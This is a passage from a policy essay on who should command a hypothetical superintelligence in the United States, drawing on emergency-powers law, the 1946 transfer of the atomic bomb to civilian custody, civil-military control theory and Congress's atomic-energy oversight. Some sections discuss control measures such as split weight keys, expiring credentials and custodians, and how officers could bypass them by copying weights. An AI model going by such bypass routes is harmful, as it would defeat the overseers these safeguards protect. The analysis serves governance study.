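Presidents can use those powers without declaring an emergency, but many other powers require a declaration. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president declares an emergency by signing a proclamation, naming the statutes he intends to use, and informing Congress. The Act does not define an emergency. Each declared emergency lapses after a year, but the president can renew it any number of times by giving notice.

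The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University, has counted more than 120 statutory powers that become available this way. For instance, a president can take over or close radio stations, or redirect money for military construction. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, he can block transactions involving property in which foreigners have an interest.

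Congress meant the 1976 National Emergencies Act to make emergencies easier to end. Four were still in force when it wrote the law, the oldest dating from 1933. The Act let both houses end an emergency by majority vote, without the president's signature. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled on a similar procedure in *INS v. Chadha*. The immigration service had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country after he overstayed his student visa, and the House of Representatives, acting alone under a clause in the immigration law, had voted to overrule that decision. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. This made the Act's procedure invalid too, and in 1985 Congress replaced it with a resolution that the president can veto.

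Since overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, 34 senators or 146 representatives can keep an emergency in force. The 17 least populous states elect 34 senators and have about 7% of the country's population. In the new Senate, the Democrats will be as many votes short of an override as of an impeachment conviction, and in the House they would need up to 40 Republican votes for an override.

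From 1985 to the start of 2026, Congress ended just one emergency by this route, the COVID-19 emergency, which President Joe Biden already planned to end a month later. The table lists the main attempts.

| Emergency | Year | House vote to end it | Senate vote to end it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border wall, first attempt | 2019 | 245–182 | 59–41 | Trump vetoed it, and an override failed in the House, 248–181 |
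| Border wall, second attempt | 2019 | 236–174 | 54–41 | Trump vetoed it, and an override failed in the Senate, 53–36 |
| COVID-19 | 2023 | 229–197 | 68–23 | Biden signed it |
| Tariffs on Canada | 2025 | none that year | 51–48 | The House did not act on it |

The last row shows that a president's allies can keep an emergency in force without a veto. The Act requires each house to vote on ending an emergency within a limited number of days. In March 2025 the Republican majority in the House resolved that the remaining days of the session would not count toward that limit for the emergency behind these tariffs.

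South Korea's president, by contrast, could not veto the Assembly's vote to end martial law.

### What judges have stopped

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, which he thought would endanger the troops. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* 55 days later.

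Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became more influential than the Court's own. He sorted presidential acts into three categories. A president is strongest when Congress has authorized the act. When Congress has been silent, the president and Congress share a "zone of twilight", in which the result may depend on events. A president is weakest when he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will, because he can then rely only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot take away. Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had chosen other ways of dealing with labor disputes. He also thought the framers had suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

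Congress has passed no law on who should command a superintelligence. A president who took command in an emergency would cite the Defense Production Act and the emergency statutes to claim Jackson's strongest category, and if that failed would fall back on the twilight zone. A statute that named a different commander and ruled out transfer in an emergency would put the same act in the weakest category, even if it left some design problems unsolved.

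The Supreme Court has recently been strict about vague emergency powers. In early 2026 it voted six to three to strike down the tariffs Trump had imposed under the 1977 law. Rozenshtein connects the ruling with the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts doubt that Congress grants vast powers in ambiguous language. Control of a superintelligence would surely count as a vast power, and neither the 1950 Act nor the 1977 law mentions AI.

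But tariffs were easier for judges to rule on. The case concerned money, which the government can pay back, and the Court ruled about a year after the first tariffs. The appeals panel was far more cautious about military AI during a war. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, because the company had not shown that his order to the agencies clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. Anthropic won on other grounds, which might not be available against an order that took command of a system without punishing anyone for speech.

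Neither Truman in 1952 nor Trump in 2026 was a defendant. In both cases, the court's remedy bound the officials who carried out the president's order. If a president instructed a superintelligence directly, a court order to the data center's staff would help only if they could stop the system.

### From a declaration to command

Suppose a private company owns an obedient superintelligence, and hackers black out several large cities one night. Before dawn, the president declares a national emergency and blames a foreign state. He uses the 1977 law to freeze the company's dealings with foreign investors and suppliers, and the Defense Production Act to make the company fill government orders first and reserve its computing power for defense. An official then tells the company to make the system also obey the White House.

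The last step has the weakest legal basis, and the company's lawyers might expect to win. But its executives would risk prosecution if they refused, and half the country would be without power. They would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary order, as Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to do if Hegseth used the Act. The judge might rule within days, but by then the president would have gained command of the system without a vote in either house. The system might also have restored power and traced the attackers, and the company would be asking the court to switch off the country's best defense during an attack.

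Ending the arrangement would be harder, because emergency powers that officials find useful tend to last. President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force 46 years later because it supports sanctions that presidents of both parties have wanted to keep. Sanctions are useful against particular countries, but a superintelligence would be useful in an epidemic, a banking panic, a drought or a war, so the government could usually point to another crisis before one was over.

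A system that searched every network for attackers would find real ones every week, so the president could justify renewal after renewal with accurate reports, without inventing a crisis. Members of Congress would also learn about the danger largely from the system itself. Each year more agencies would have reorganized their work around it, so ending the emergency would mean shutting down services. Some senators would therefore have sincere reasons to continue the emergency, and even one who thought the original declaration unlawful might still vote to do so. The president would need only 34 senators to vote that way.

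A president could also act without declaring a national emergency. The government put heavy pressure on Anthropic with procurement law and a social media post, so reforming the National Emergencies Act alone would leave a good deal of executive power untouched.

### Letting a president act, but not for long

The case for emergency powers is serious. Legislators cannot foresee every danger, and a crisis may prevent them from meeting. If thieves were copying the weights of a superintelligence, or if the system began to disobey, even a day's delay could be disastrous, so somebody would need the authority to act at once. A clear power with narrow limits is also safer than none, because a president without lawful powers might act anyway. Truman believed that he was protecting soldiers in the field, and a later president with the same belief might ignore a court if the law left him no way to respond.

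Most of these examples call for the power to stop or isolate a system, and few require the power to command it for every purpose. Congress could give the president the first power in advance and withhold the second. Shutting down a system can also do harm, especially if hospitals and power companies rely on it, but a president cannot spy on opponents with a system that is switched off. For attacks that only a superintelligence could repel, a statute could list the defensive operations the president may order and exclude domestic surveillance. Rozenshtein argues more broadly that Congress should write the rules for military AI. He thinks that if it had already done so for surveillance and autonomous weapons, Hegseth's threat would never have arisen.

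The best-known safeguard is automatic expiry. Senator Mike Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act, introduced in 2019, would end each emergency after 30 days unless both houses voted to continue it. This is compatible with *Chadha* because the power would expire under a law that a president had signed, rather than being overturned by Congress alone. It would also greatly reduce the number of votes needed to end an emergency over a president's objection.

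| Rule | Votes needed to end an emergency that the president wants to keep |
|---|---|
| The 1976 law as first written | 51 senators and 218 representatives |
| The law since 1985 | 67 senators and 290 representatives |
| Expiry unless both houses renew | 51 senators or 218 representatives |

Some American powers already lapse without Congress's approval. After Trump lost the tariff case, he turned to a clause in the Trade Act of 1974 that allows a surcharge on imports for 150 days. Only Congress can extend it beyond that.

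Expiry dates do less to limit emergency powers when the legislature renews them by habit, as Congress has done with the Defense Production Act. In "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed requiring larger majorities for successive extensions. A simple majority could approve an emergency for two or three months, but the next extension would need 60% of the legislature, the one after that 70%, and later ones 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension needs a simple majority and later ones need 60%. Rising thresholds suit a superintelligence well because renewal would become harder as the government grew more dependent on the system. But in a long war, just over a fifth of the legislature could block an extension and take away the country's main defense.

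None of these rules would work if the system kept obeying the president after the legal deadline. The emergency credentials, like those that expire on Inauguration Day, would have to stop working on the date in the statute unless the clerks of both houses supplied new ones.

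## Army or civilians: the contest over the atomic bomb in 1945 and 1946

Congress has never decided who should command a superintelligence, but in 1946 it did decide who should hold the atomic bomb. The Army held it at the time. General Leslie Groves had run the Manhattan Project since September 1942, with its own factories, laboratories and security officers, and he told as few people about it as he could. Harry Truman, who had been vice president for 12 weeks, learned what the project was making only after Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945 and he became president. On 13 July, three days before the first test, Groves's deputy signed a receipt for the plutonium that the Los Alamos scientists handed over. This was the first transfer of a weapon's nuclear parts, according to the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary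 of Defense (Atomic Energy). The government did not finally settle who should keep such parts until 1967.

### Two bills

In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that the Army had helped to draft, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The bill proposed a part-time board to set policy and a full-time administrator and deputy to do the daily work. Active-duty military officers could fill any of these posts. The part-time board would have relied on the administrator for most of its information, so an officer in that job could have run American atomic energy.

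The bill divided the scientists. Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found it acceptable. Many of their colleagues in Chicago and Oak Ridge did not, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They had tolerated military control of research during the war and now wanted it to end. They particularly disliked the penalties for breaking security rules, which were up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Time's *The Guilty Men* reports that some talked of defying the Army's rules to force a showdown. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator from Michigan, held the bill up in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support.

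On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute bill with a full-time civilian commission. Groves objected to its weak security provisions and the small role it gave the military. According to Atomic Archive, he also thought that part-time posts would attract more eminent people. That was a fair point, but commissioners with other jobs would have relied on their staff even more. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Groves's warnings about security became more persuasive.

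Vandenberg's compromise was a committee of officers who would follow the commission's work and could appeal its decisions, because he did not want "a single closed door" between the military and the program. His first version let the officers look into anything they thought relevant to national security. After a public outcry, he narrowed this to military applications. Time reported that the House still wanted one military member on the commission itself but gave way to the Senate. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had gone to Washington to lobby, called the result "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

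Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It put civilians in charge of atomic energy, as the scientists had wanted, but its secrecy rules were far stricter than they had wanted. A court could sentence someone to death for passing on atomic secrets with intent to harm the United States, if the jury recommended it.

### What the commission owned

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, whoever had produced it. The commission also owned every plant that could make enough of either for a bomb within a reasonable time, although contractors could run the plants. The president had to transfer all existing bombs and bomb parts to the commission, along with the Army's patents and technical data. Private owners could keep uranium ore but needed a license to move it after mining it.

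The president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent. After a two-year start-up period they served staggered five-year terms. The president could remove them for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a list that did not include policy disagreement. Commissioners could hold no other job, which kept serving officers out. However, the post of director of the division that handled military uses was reserved for an officer.

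The commission had to consult Vandenberg's Military Liaison Committee on every matter that the committee considered military, including the manufacture and storage of bombs. If the committee objected to a decision, it could appeal to the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy, who could take the dispute to the president. Congress also set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission.

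The commission could build bombs only with the president's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. He could also direct it, without a vote in Congress, to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defense required it. The commission owned the bombs and had custody of them until then, but it had no authority to order their use.

### How the weapons went back to the military

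The Army held every American bomb when it lost the argument, and it complied with the law. In December 1946 its negotiators asked that the Army store some bombs and material, but the commission put off the question and the Army handed over what it had. When Truman learned the size of the stockpile in April 1947, he was shocked that there were only about 13 bombs and that none was assembled.

By 1948 the military wanted the bombs back. On 21 July, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, argued to Truman that crews had to know the weapon they would drop, including its faults, and that splitting responsibility between two agencies risked confusion in a surprise attack. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, replied that the bomb was not an ordinary weapon and that the people who designed it should keep inspecting it. Norris Bradbury, who directed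 Los Alamos, doubted that soldiers could learn to maintain it.

Truman sided with Lilienthal two days later. He had already told Forrestal that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb, according to Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*. He also told Forrestal that the coming election had influenced his decision. Truman's budget director, James Webb, dreaded handing atomic bombs to "competing, jealous, insubordinate" services. In May he had watched Truman reprimand the service chiefs in writing for ignoring instructions.

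In practice, the military already did most of the work of storing and guarding the bombs. At one storage site, known as Baker, the Atomic Energy Commission had 11 employees and the armed forces had about 500, including some 200 guards. By March 1951 the commission's own chairman, Gordon Dean, was calling its custody an empty concept.

The nuclear capsule of an early bomb was separate from the rest of it, so presidents could hand the bombs over gradually, giving the military the casings while civilians kept the capsules. In June 1950 Truman transferred 90 casings for training, and after the Korean War began he sent more casings to bases in Britain. In April 1951 he released nine complete bombs to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the senator's nephew, who acted as Truman's personal representative. Dwight Eisenhower released many more, though from 1955 he left the most powerful bombs in the commission's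 custody even when they were on warships. Keeping civilian custodians at sea proved impractical, so in 1956 the commission gave custody to the ships' captains, who were also the Navy officers who would have used the bombs.

| Year | Weapons held by the commission | Weapons held by the military | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
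| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

The weapon counts come from Wainstein's study. Censors blacked out many of the figures in the Pentagon's own history, as Wellerstein (2018) explains in *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons*, but later released some for that study.

By 1966 the commission held about 1,800 weapons, roughly 6% of the stockpile. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed handing them over to the military, which would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Lyndon Johnson agreed in February 1967. By then, missiles had cut the time for decisions from hours to minutes, and the military had shown that it could look after the weapons.

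But the ease of the transfer is a warning to anyone drafting a similar law for a superintelligence. Congress protected the commissioners from dismissal but let the president take away what they were guarding. To keep an AI system in the custody of a civilian body, Congress would have to require its own consent before anyone transferred the system, its credentials or the authority to retrain it.

### The armed forces as commander

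The record since 1967 is the best argument for giving a superintelligence to the military. American officers have held thousands of nuclear weapons for almost sixty years, and nobody has detonated one without authorization. They train for rare emergencies, vet their people and rehearse routine procedures. The Army also gave up the most powerful weapon in the world in 1946 after losing a vote in Congress, which is also evidence that it accepts civilian law.

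The military's record on security is weaker. Groves kept the bomb secret from most of Congress, but Soviet intelligence knew about it before Truman did, partly through Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. Experience doesn't rule out gross mistakes either. In August 2007 an Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without realizing that the warheads were real, and nobody noticed they were missing for about 36 hours.

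Unlike most civilian officials, officers are also bound by military law, which requires them to obey lawful orders and punishes them for carrying out plainly criminal ones. If a president had to send orders to a superintelligence through a chain of officers, each of them could refuse, which is safer than letting the president instruct it alone. This safeguard is hard to rely on, though. After American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in 1968, a court-martial convicted only Lieutenant William Calley. Officers also depend on military lawyers to tell them what is unlawful, and in February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks to a president's orders. A chain of command for a superintelligence might contain only a dozen officers, and a president could replace them all in a week.

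One argument against military command is that officers would judge every use of the system by whether it helped to win wars. In the hearings of 1956 and 1957, the Army's General James Gavin put his service's requirement at 151,000 nuclear weapons, of which 106,000 were for the battlefield. His job was to think about land war, and he would probably have used a superintelligence for that too, when it might have been used to cure diseases. Civilian control would not necessarily solve this problem. Under the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, the stockpile grew from 13 weapons to more than 1,100 in six years, because the Cold War shaped civilians' priorities as well.

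Secrecy is a more serious objection, because it would keep most outsiders from learning what the system did. A military commander would have good reasons to classify the orders given to the system, but classification would also hide an order to spy on a senator.

The most serious objection is that nobody could correct the armed forces if they went wrong. A government can send soldiers as a last resort if a police force or a ministry defies the law. If the soldiers defy it, the government has to hope that they disagree with one another, as they did in Seoul. An army with an obedient superintelligence would rely less on soldiers who might dissent, and it would have less to fear from anyone else.

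The early custody arrangements offered some protection, even when they looked meaningless. The United States later required that anyone without authorization should need "an act of force" to get at the weapons it stored for its NATO allies. The 11 civilians at Baker could never have beaten 500 soldiers, but soldiers who wanted the bombs without permission would have had to push them aside, and nobody could have mistaken that for routine business. Civilian custodians could likewise make an unauthorized attempt to take control of a superintelligence obvious, which would offer protection provided that somebody outside was still strong enough to respond.

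### Controlling an agent that never shirks

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington set out the older of political scientists' two main theories of why armies obey civilians. Under what he called subjective control, a civilian group binds the army to its own interests, for instance by promoting officers who support it. Huntington preferred objective control, in which civilians let officers run military affairs and officers stay out of politics in return. He expected officers to keep this bargain out of professional pride, since a professional officer serves whichever government is legitimate.

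The bargain requires a boundary between military and political matters, and the bomb had already blurred it. Wainstein records that Lilienthal saw the custody dispute as partly an attempt to find out whether the country would use the bomb at all, and against whom. A superintelligence would leave hardly any boundary, because the same system could plan a military campaign and draft the budget. Officers with a free hand over it would therefore have a free hand over politics as well.

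Peter Feaver relies less on professional pride. In *Armed Servants* (2003) he treats civilians as employers who cannot see everything that their employees do. Officers "work" when they do what the civilians want and "shirk" when they do what they themselves prefer, which may involve a great deal of effort. Civilians decide how closely to monitor them and whether to punish them. In its simplest form, an officer complies if

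*b* < *p* × *c*,

where *b* is what the officer gains by shirking, *p* is the chance that civilians find out and punish it, and *c* is the cost of the punishment. If shirking is worth 10 to an officer and punishment costs 40, the officer will comply as long as the chance of punishment is above 25%. After the missile flight of 2007 the defense secretary, Robert Gates, showed that *c* could be large. The following June he forced out both the civilian head of the Air Force and its top general, largely over its handling of nuclear weapons.

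If civilians commanded an AI that never shirked, they would no longer need to deter it, and much of Feaver's theory would have nothing to explain. But the theory also assumes that civilians should prevail. Feaver holds that they have a right to be wrong, which is reasonable when voters can later remove them and soldiers will balk at a crime. An AI that never shirked would carry out even a president's mistaken or criminal orders, so it is the civilians who would need monitoring, and Feaver's theory doesn't provide for anyone to monitor them.

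The theory fails in a different way if only officers can operate the system. The AI still never shirks, but it works for the officers, who may. Civilians would learn what it had done from the officers and from the system's own reports. If that cut the chance of punishment from 25% to 5%, the penalty would have to exceed 200 to have the same effect. The penalty would probably soon shrink instead, since civilians could hardly dismiss the only people who knew how to run the country's defenses.

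Training civilian operators would help, and so would giving civilians control of a part the system could not run without, as the commission once kept the capsules of nuclear material. For example, engineers could split the key that unlocks the model weights and give half to a civilian body. But such a safeguard can disappear, as it did when designers later sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon, which made the weapon quicker to use and left civilians with no separate part to hold. Weights are also easier to copy than plutonium, and if officers made an unlocked copy, they could run it without the civilians' half of the key.

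### A technology the state did not build

The comparison with 1946 is weakest on ownership. The government had paid for the bomb, and the Army owned the plants, so Congress only had to transfer property between public bodies. It outlawed private production of plutonium and enriched uranium when there was no private industry to object, and it promised compensation to the few people who might own some. Private companies could not own power reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954.

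Companies are building advanced AI with investors' money and selling it to hospitals, banks and schoolchildren. Under a law modeled on the 1946 Act, the government would have to buy these companies out or confiscate their assets, and then decide whether and how to keep serving their customers. A hospital's diagnostic service would depend on military priorities if the armed forces took over the AI behind it. If the companies kept control, the military would have to bargain over terms like other customers, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

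The 1946 Act allowed some private work. Laboratories could own equipment too small to produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time, and the commission could give researchers material as long as no one received enough for a weapon. Congress could set a similar limit for AI, leaving ordinary models to the market and taking custody of any system trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Physicists could calculate how much plutonium a bomb needed, and that amount fell only slowly as designs improved. But nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence needs, and better methods keep reducing the amount required for any given ability, so a limit set one year could leave a dangerous system in private hands the next.

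The timing was also different. Congress acted a year after Hiroshima, when everyone knew what the bomb could do and only the United States had it. The scientists who fought the May-Johnson bill had leverage because the government still needed them and they could threaten to go back to their universities. AI researchers would lose that leverage once AI did most of their work.

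## Congress as director: the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and the problem of speed

Congress paid for the atomic bomb without any debate, then spent nearly a year arguing over who should control it. Almost all of its 531 members at the time knew nothing of the Manhattan Project, but a few leaders did know and helped keep it secret from the others. Aschenbrenner is therefore mostly right when he remarks, in his plan for a national AI project, that Congress knew nothing of it.

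### The seven who knew

In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, told three leaders of the House about the bomb. In June, Stimson and Bush told four senators. The seven included Speaker Sam Rayburn and the leaders of both parties in each house (Pry 2010, *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*). One of the senators was invited by telephone an hour before the meeting and warned not to tell even his staff where he was going, according to *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Statecraft's interview with the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson.

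The leaders then hid the money. In 1944 Congress approved $800 million for the bomb under the heading "expediting production". Groves later recalled that Rayburn learned in advance where the requests would appear in the bill, and that he and the other two House leaders told a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question them. Edmondson read the floor debates and found that nobody had questioned the requests.

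Some members became suspicious anyway, because the project employed 120,000 people and constituents talked. In his February *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, reported "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. The War Department had already refused to let Truman's Senate committee inspect the plutonium plant in Washington State. Now Albert Engel, a Republican on the subcommittee that approved the Army's money, was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project himself. He advised Stimson to show Engel roughly what the Army had spent on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for a while.

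Pry argues that historians underrate Congress, because the Manhattan Project would have been impossible without congressional leaders. He is right that the project needed them for money. But they approved the weapon on the word of a few men they trusted, with no experts of their own, and nobody asked them in 1945 whether to drop it on Japan. Briefing them helped the Army get Congress's consent but gave Congress no control over how the bomb was used.

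A superintelligence project could hardly hide its data centers, but it might hide what it did inside them, because it would employ far fewer people who could talk to their representatives.

### A committee with a right to know

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave Congress a much stronger position. It created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from either house could belong to the same party. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities, so its members could ask about work in progress as well as finished work.

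Every bill on atomic energy went to the Joint Committee. Normally a committee in each house works on its own version of a bill, and the two houses then settle their differences. The Joint Committee could send both houses the same text, with explanations based on secret data that no other committee could see. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) compares it to a one-chamber legislature inside a two-chamber Congress, and notes that no other permanent joint committee of modern times has had the authority to handle legislation.

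Congress did not plan for the committee to become so powerful. The Senate report on the 1946 bill described the committee's job mainly as keeping Congress informed about the commission's work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee's later power came from personalities and circumstances. It gradually gained authority over the commission's budget and a legislative veto that let it intervene in some decisions while the executive was still making them.

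The Joint Committee used this influence in the dispute over the hydrogen bomb. After the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash program to build the bomb, and three of the five commissioners also advised against one. Brien McMahon, by then the committee's chairman, lobbied Truman hard for it, and Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. A 1962 assessment quoted by the Congressional Research Service credits the committee with the decision, as well as with saving the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, from hostile admirals and bringing about almost all progress in civilian nuclear power. It gives the committee too much credit for the hydrogen bomb, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff also wanted. But the committee clearly helped to set policy, which Rayburn and the others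 had never done during the war.

Critics came to think the committee was too committed to atomic energy to oversee it impartially. It acted independently of the commission, which it often pushed to go faster, but its members wanted more weapons and reactors whichever party was in charge. They could serve for as long as they stayed in Congress. Melvin Price of Illinois joined in 1946 and stayed for about 30 years. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, named after him and Senator Clinton Anderson, another member, limited what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident. Skeptics in the rest of Congress could hardly challenge the members' judgement without seeing the secret data behind it.

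By the 1970s the public was more worried about reactor safety, and the committee looked like a lobby for the industry it was supposed to watch. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because the agency both promoted and regulated reactors. In January 1977 the House took away the Joint Committee's power over bills, and that August Congress abolished it. The duty to keep legislators informed survived, as the U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* records, but the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now report to several ordinary committees.

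A joint committee on superintelligence would face a worse form of the same danger. Its members would have access to the most impressive machine in the world, and might soon believe that more problems required it. Term limits would help. When the Senate set up its intelligence committee in 1976, it limited members to eight years, but it dropped the limit in 2004 because members were leaving just as they had learned the subject. Letting a few committees with different interests see the same information would probably work better, though more people could then leak it.

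### Why Congress cannot simply give the orders

The Joint Committee gave advice, blocked actions and provided money, but it did not run the bomb program. Senator Mike Mansfield nevertheless proposed a similar committee for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in the 1950s, calling the atomic one a model for congressional participation in control. In *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, the agency objected that control of an executive department belongs to the executive branch, and that such an arrangement would be "almost unworkable". The agency had an interest in avoiding scrutiny, but the Supreme Court later took a similar view of the law.

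The *Chadha* decision of 1983 ended the legislative veto. Three years later, in *Bowsher v. Synar*, the Court considered a law that let the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, determine spending cuts that the president then had to make. Congress could remove the comptroller general, so the Court held that he could not exercise executive power. The same objection would apply to an official who operated a superintelligence on Congress's behalf. Under the present Constitution, Congress can direct a superintelligence only by legislating what somebody else, or perhaps the system itself, must do.

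Other countries could let their parliaments do more, and there are good reasons to involve a legislature. A president can give an order in private, but if an order needs a legislative majority, hundreds of people have to hear about it, including the opposition, and any of them can object. No single legislator would gain enough from a self-coup to make it worth organizing one with all the others.

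A legislature protects minorities less well. A majority party could openly order a superintelligence to redraw every electoral district in its favor, or to write laws that hurt only the other party's supporters, and all its members would gain. Like a president, a legislature in command would need limits that a bare majority could not change.

### Germany's parliamentary army

In 1994 Germany's Constitutional Court held that the government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the elected lower house, before it sends armed forces into operations abroad. Under a 2005 statute, the government must specify the mission, area, legal basis, maximum number of soldiers, duration and cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, and it can withdraw its consent later. Mandates usually last a year or less, so the government must seek consent again to continue a longer operation.

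The Bundestag can veto a military deployment and has a say over its length and size, but it cannot initiate one. It has almost always approved what the government asked for. In November 2001, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder tied a vote on deploying troops against terrorism to a vote of confidence in himself, and won with two votes more than he needed. Several members of his coalition who doubted the mission had to choose between accepting it and bringing down their own government.

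If danger is imminent, the German government may send troops before the Bundestag consents. It must then ask for consent without delay, and must end the operation if the Bundestag refuses. In February 2011 two military aircraft carrying armed soldiers flew to the Libyan desert and rescued 132 people, 22 of them German. The government never asked for a vote. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2015 that it did not have to, because the operation had ended before the Bundestag could have decided. The government only had to inform the Bundestag promptly and fully.

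This is sensible for a rescue flight, since a vote could not have called the aircraft back. But a superintelligence might finish most of its operations before a parliament could meet, and under this reasoning those operations would not need a vote. A country that wanted to copy the German rule would have to require a vote on completed operations too. To give that vote force, a refusal could suspend the government's emergency authority until the legislature restored it.

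### Sixty days of debate

Congress can move quickly. Both houses authorized the president to use force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and George W. Bush signed the authorization on 18 September. In 2020 Senate Republicans introduced a pandemic relief act on 19 March. The Senate passed a much-revised version, worth about $2.2 trillion, by 96 votes to none, and Donald Trump signed it on 27 March.

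In both cases Congress was fast because hardly anyone disagreed. Only one member of Congress voted against the 2001 authorization. A legislature moves much more slowly when it has to choose between serious alternatives, which is when its judgement is most useful.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives Congress time to debate a military operation. A president who sends troops into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours and withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress agrees to the operation. He can take up to 30 more days if the troops need them to leave safely. Congress passed the resolution over Richard Nixon's veto to prevent another war like Vietnam from growing without its approval.

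Suppose a superintelligence works 50 times faster than people. During 60 days of debate, it would do 3,000 days of human work, or about eight years' worth. The table applies the same assumption to other delays.

| Delay | Length | Equivalent work by the system |
|---|---|---|
| A president's night of sleep | 8 hours | 17 days |
| Report under the War Powers Resolution | 48 hours | 100 days |
| From the attacks of 2001 to the votes in Congress | 3 days | 5 months |
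| The relief act of 2020, from introduction to signature | 8 days | 13 months |
| The War Powers limit | 60 days | 8.2 years |
| The Super Intelligence Force's deadline for its report | 120 days | 16 years |
| The life of one Congress | 2 years | 100 years |

By these numbers, any human commander would slow the system down. A president who sleeps on a decision delays it by the equivalent of more than two weeks of its own time, so replacing Congress with a president would shorten the delay but come nowhere near removing it. Only a standing order could let the system work at full speed, and a legislature can write one as well as a president can.

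The calculation also overstates the harm of waiting. A system that thinks 50 times faster cannot make concrete set or a patient recover 50 times faster, so many projects would spend most of the 60 days waiting for physical processes. The system could also continue with work that Congress had already approved. Delay would do the most harm in a contest against another fast system, for instance over control of a power grid, which might be decided in a few hours.

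The definition of hostilities may do more to weaken the War Powers Resolution than the length of its deadline. When the bombing of Libya passed 60 days in May 2011, Barack Obama continued it without authorization. His lawyers argued that it did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties and none were on the ground. On 24 June the House voted 295 to 123 against authorizing the operation and 238 to 180 against restricting its funding, and the bombing continued. A superintelligence that crippled another country's banks would put no soldiers at risk, so a president could similarly argue that the 60 days had never begun.

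### Orders written in advance

A legislature could direct a superintelligence without approving each act. It could decide beforehand what the system is for, what it must never do, how much computing power each purpose may use and when its authority ends. The system would then work at its own speed within those limits while legislators debated the next set. Legislatures already govern this way. Congress, for example, sets the rules for federal pensions but doesn't approve individual payments.

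A vague order leaves the real decision to whoever interprets it. The 2001 authorization allows "all necessary and appropriate force" against those who the president determines planned or aided the September 11 attacks, or harbored those who did. Congress had rejected the White House's first draft, which would also have covered future terrorism by anyone. Successive presidents still used the narrower text against groups that did not exist in 2001, including the Islamic State, arguing that these groups were successors or associates of al-Qaeda. The authorization has no expiry date, and presidents have cited it for operations in more than a dozen countries.

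Numerical limits leave officials less room for interpretation. The relief act of 2020 set aside $349 billion for loans that small businesses would not have to repay if they kept their staff. The program opened on 3 April and ran out of money on 16 April. Officials could not reinterpret the figure, so new loans stopped until Congress provided more money a week later. Congress could likewise give a superintelligence a fixed number of computing hours for defense and another for medicine, and have outsiders measure the data center's use. Better methods would slowly loosen this limit by letting the system do more with each hour, just as they would loosen a limit on training.

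Specific prohibitions are also easier to apply than broad purposes. A ban on reading any resident's private messages without a warrant from a judge, for example, leaves little to interpret. But legislators would still have to anticipate each abuse.

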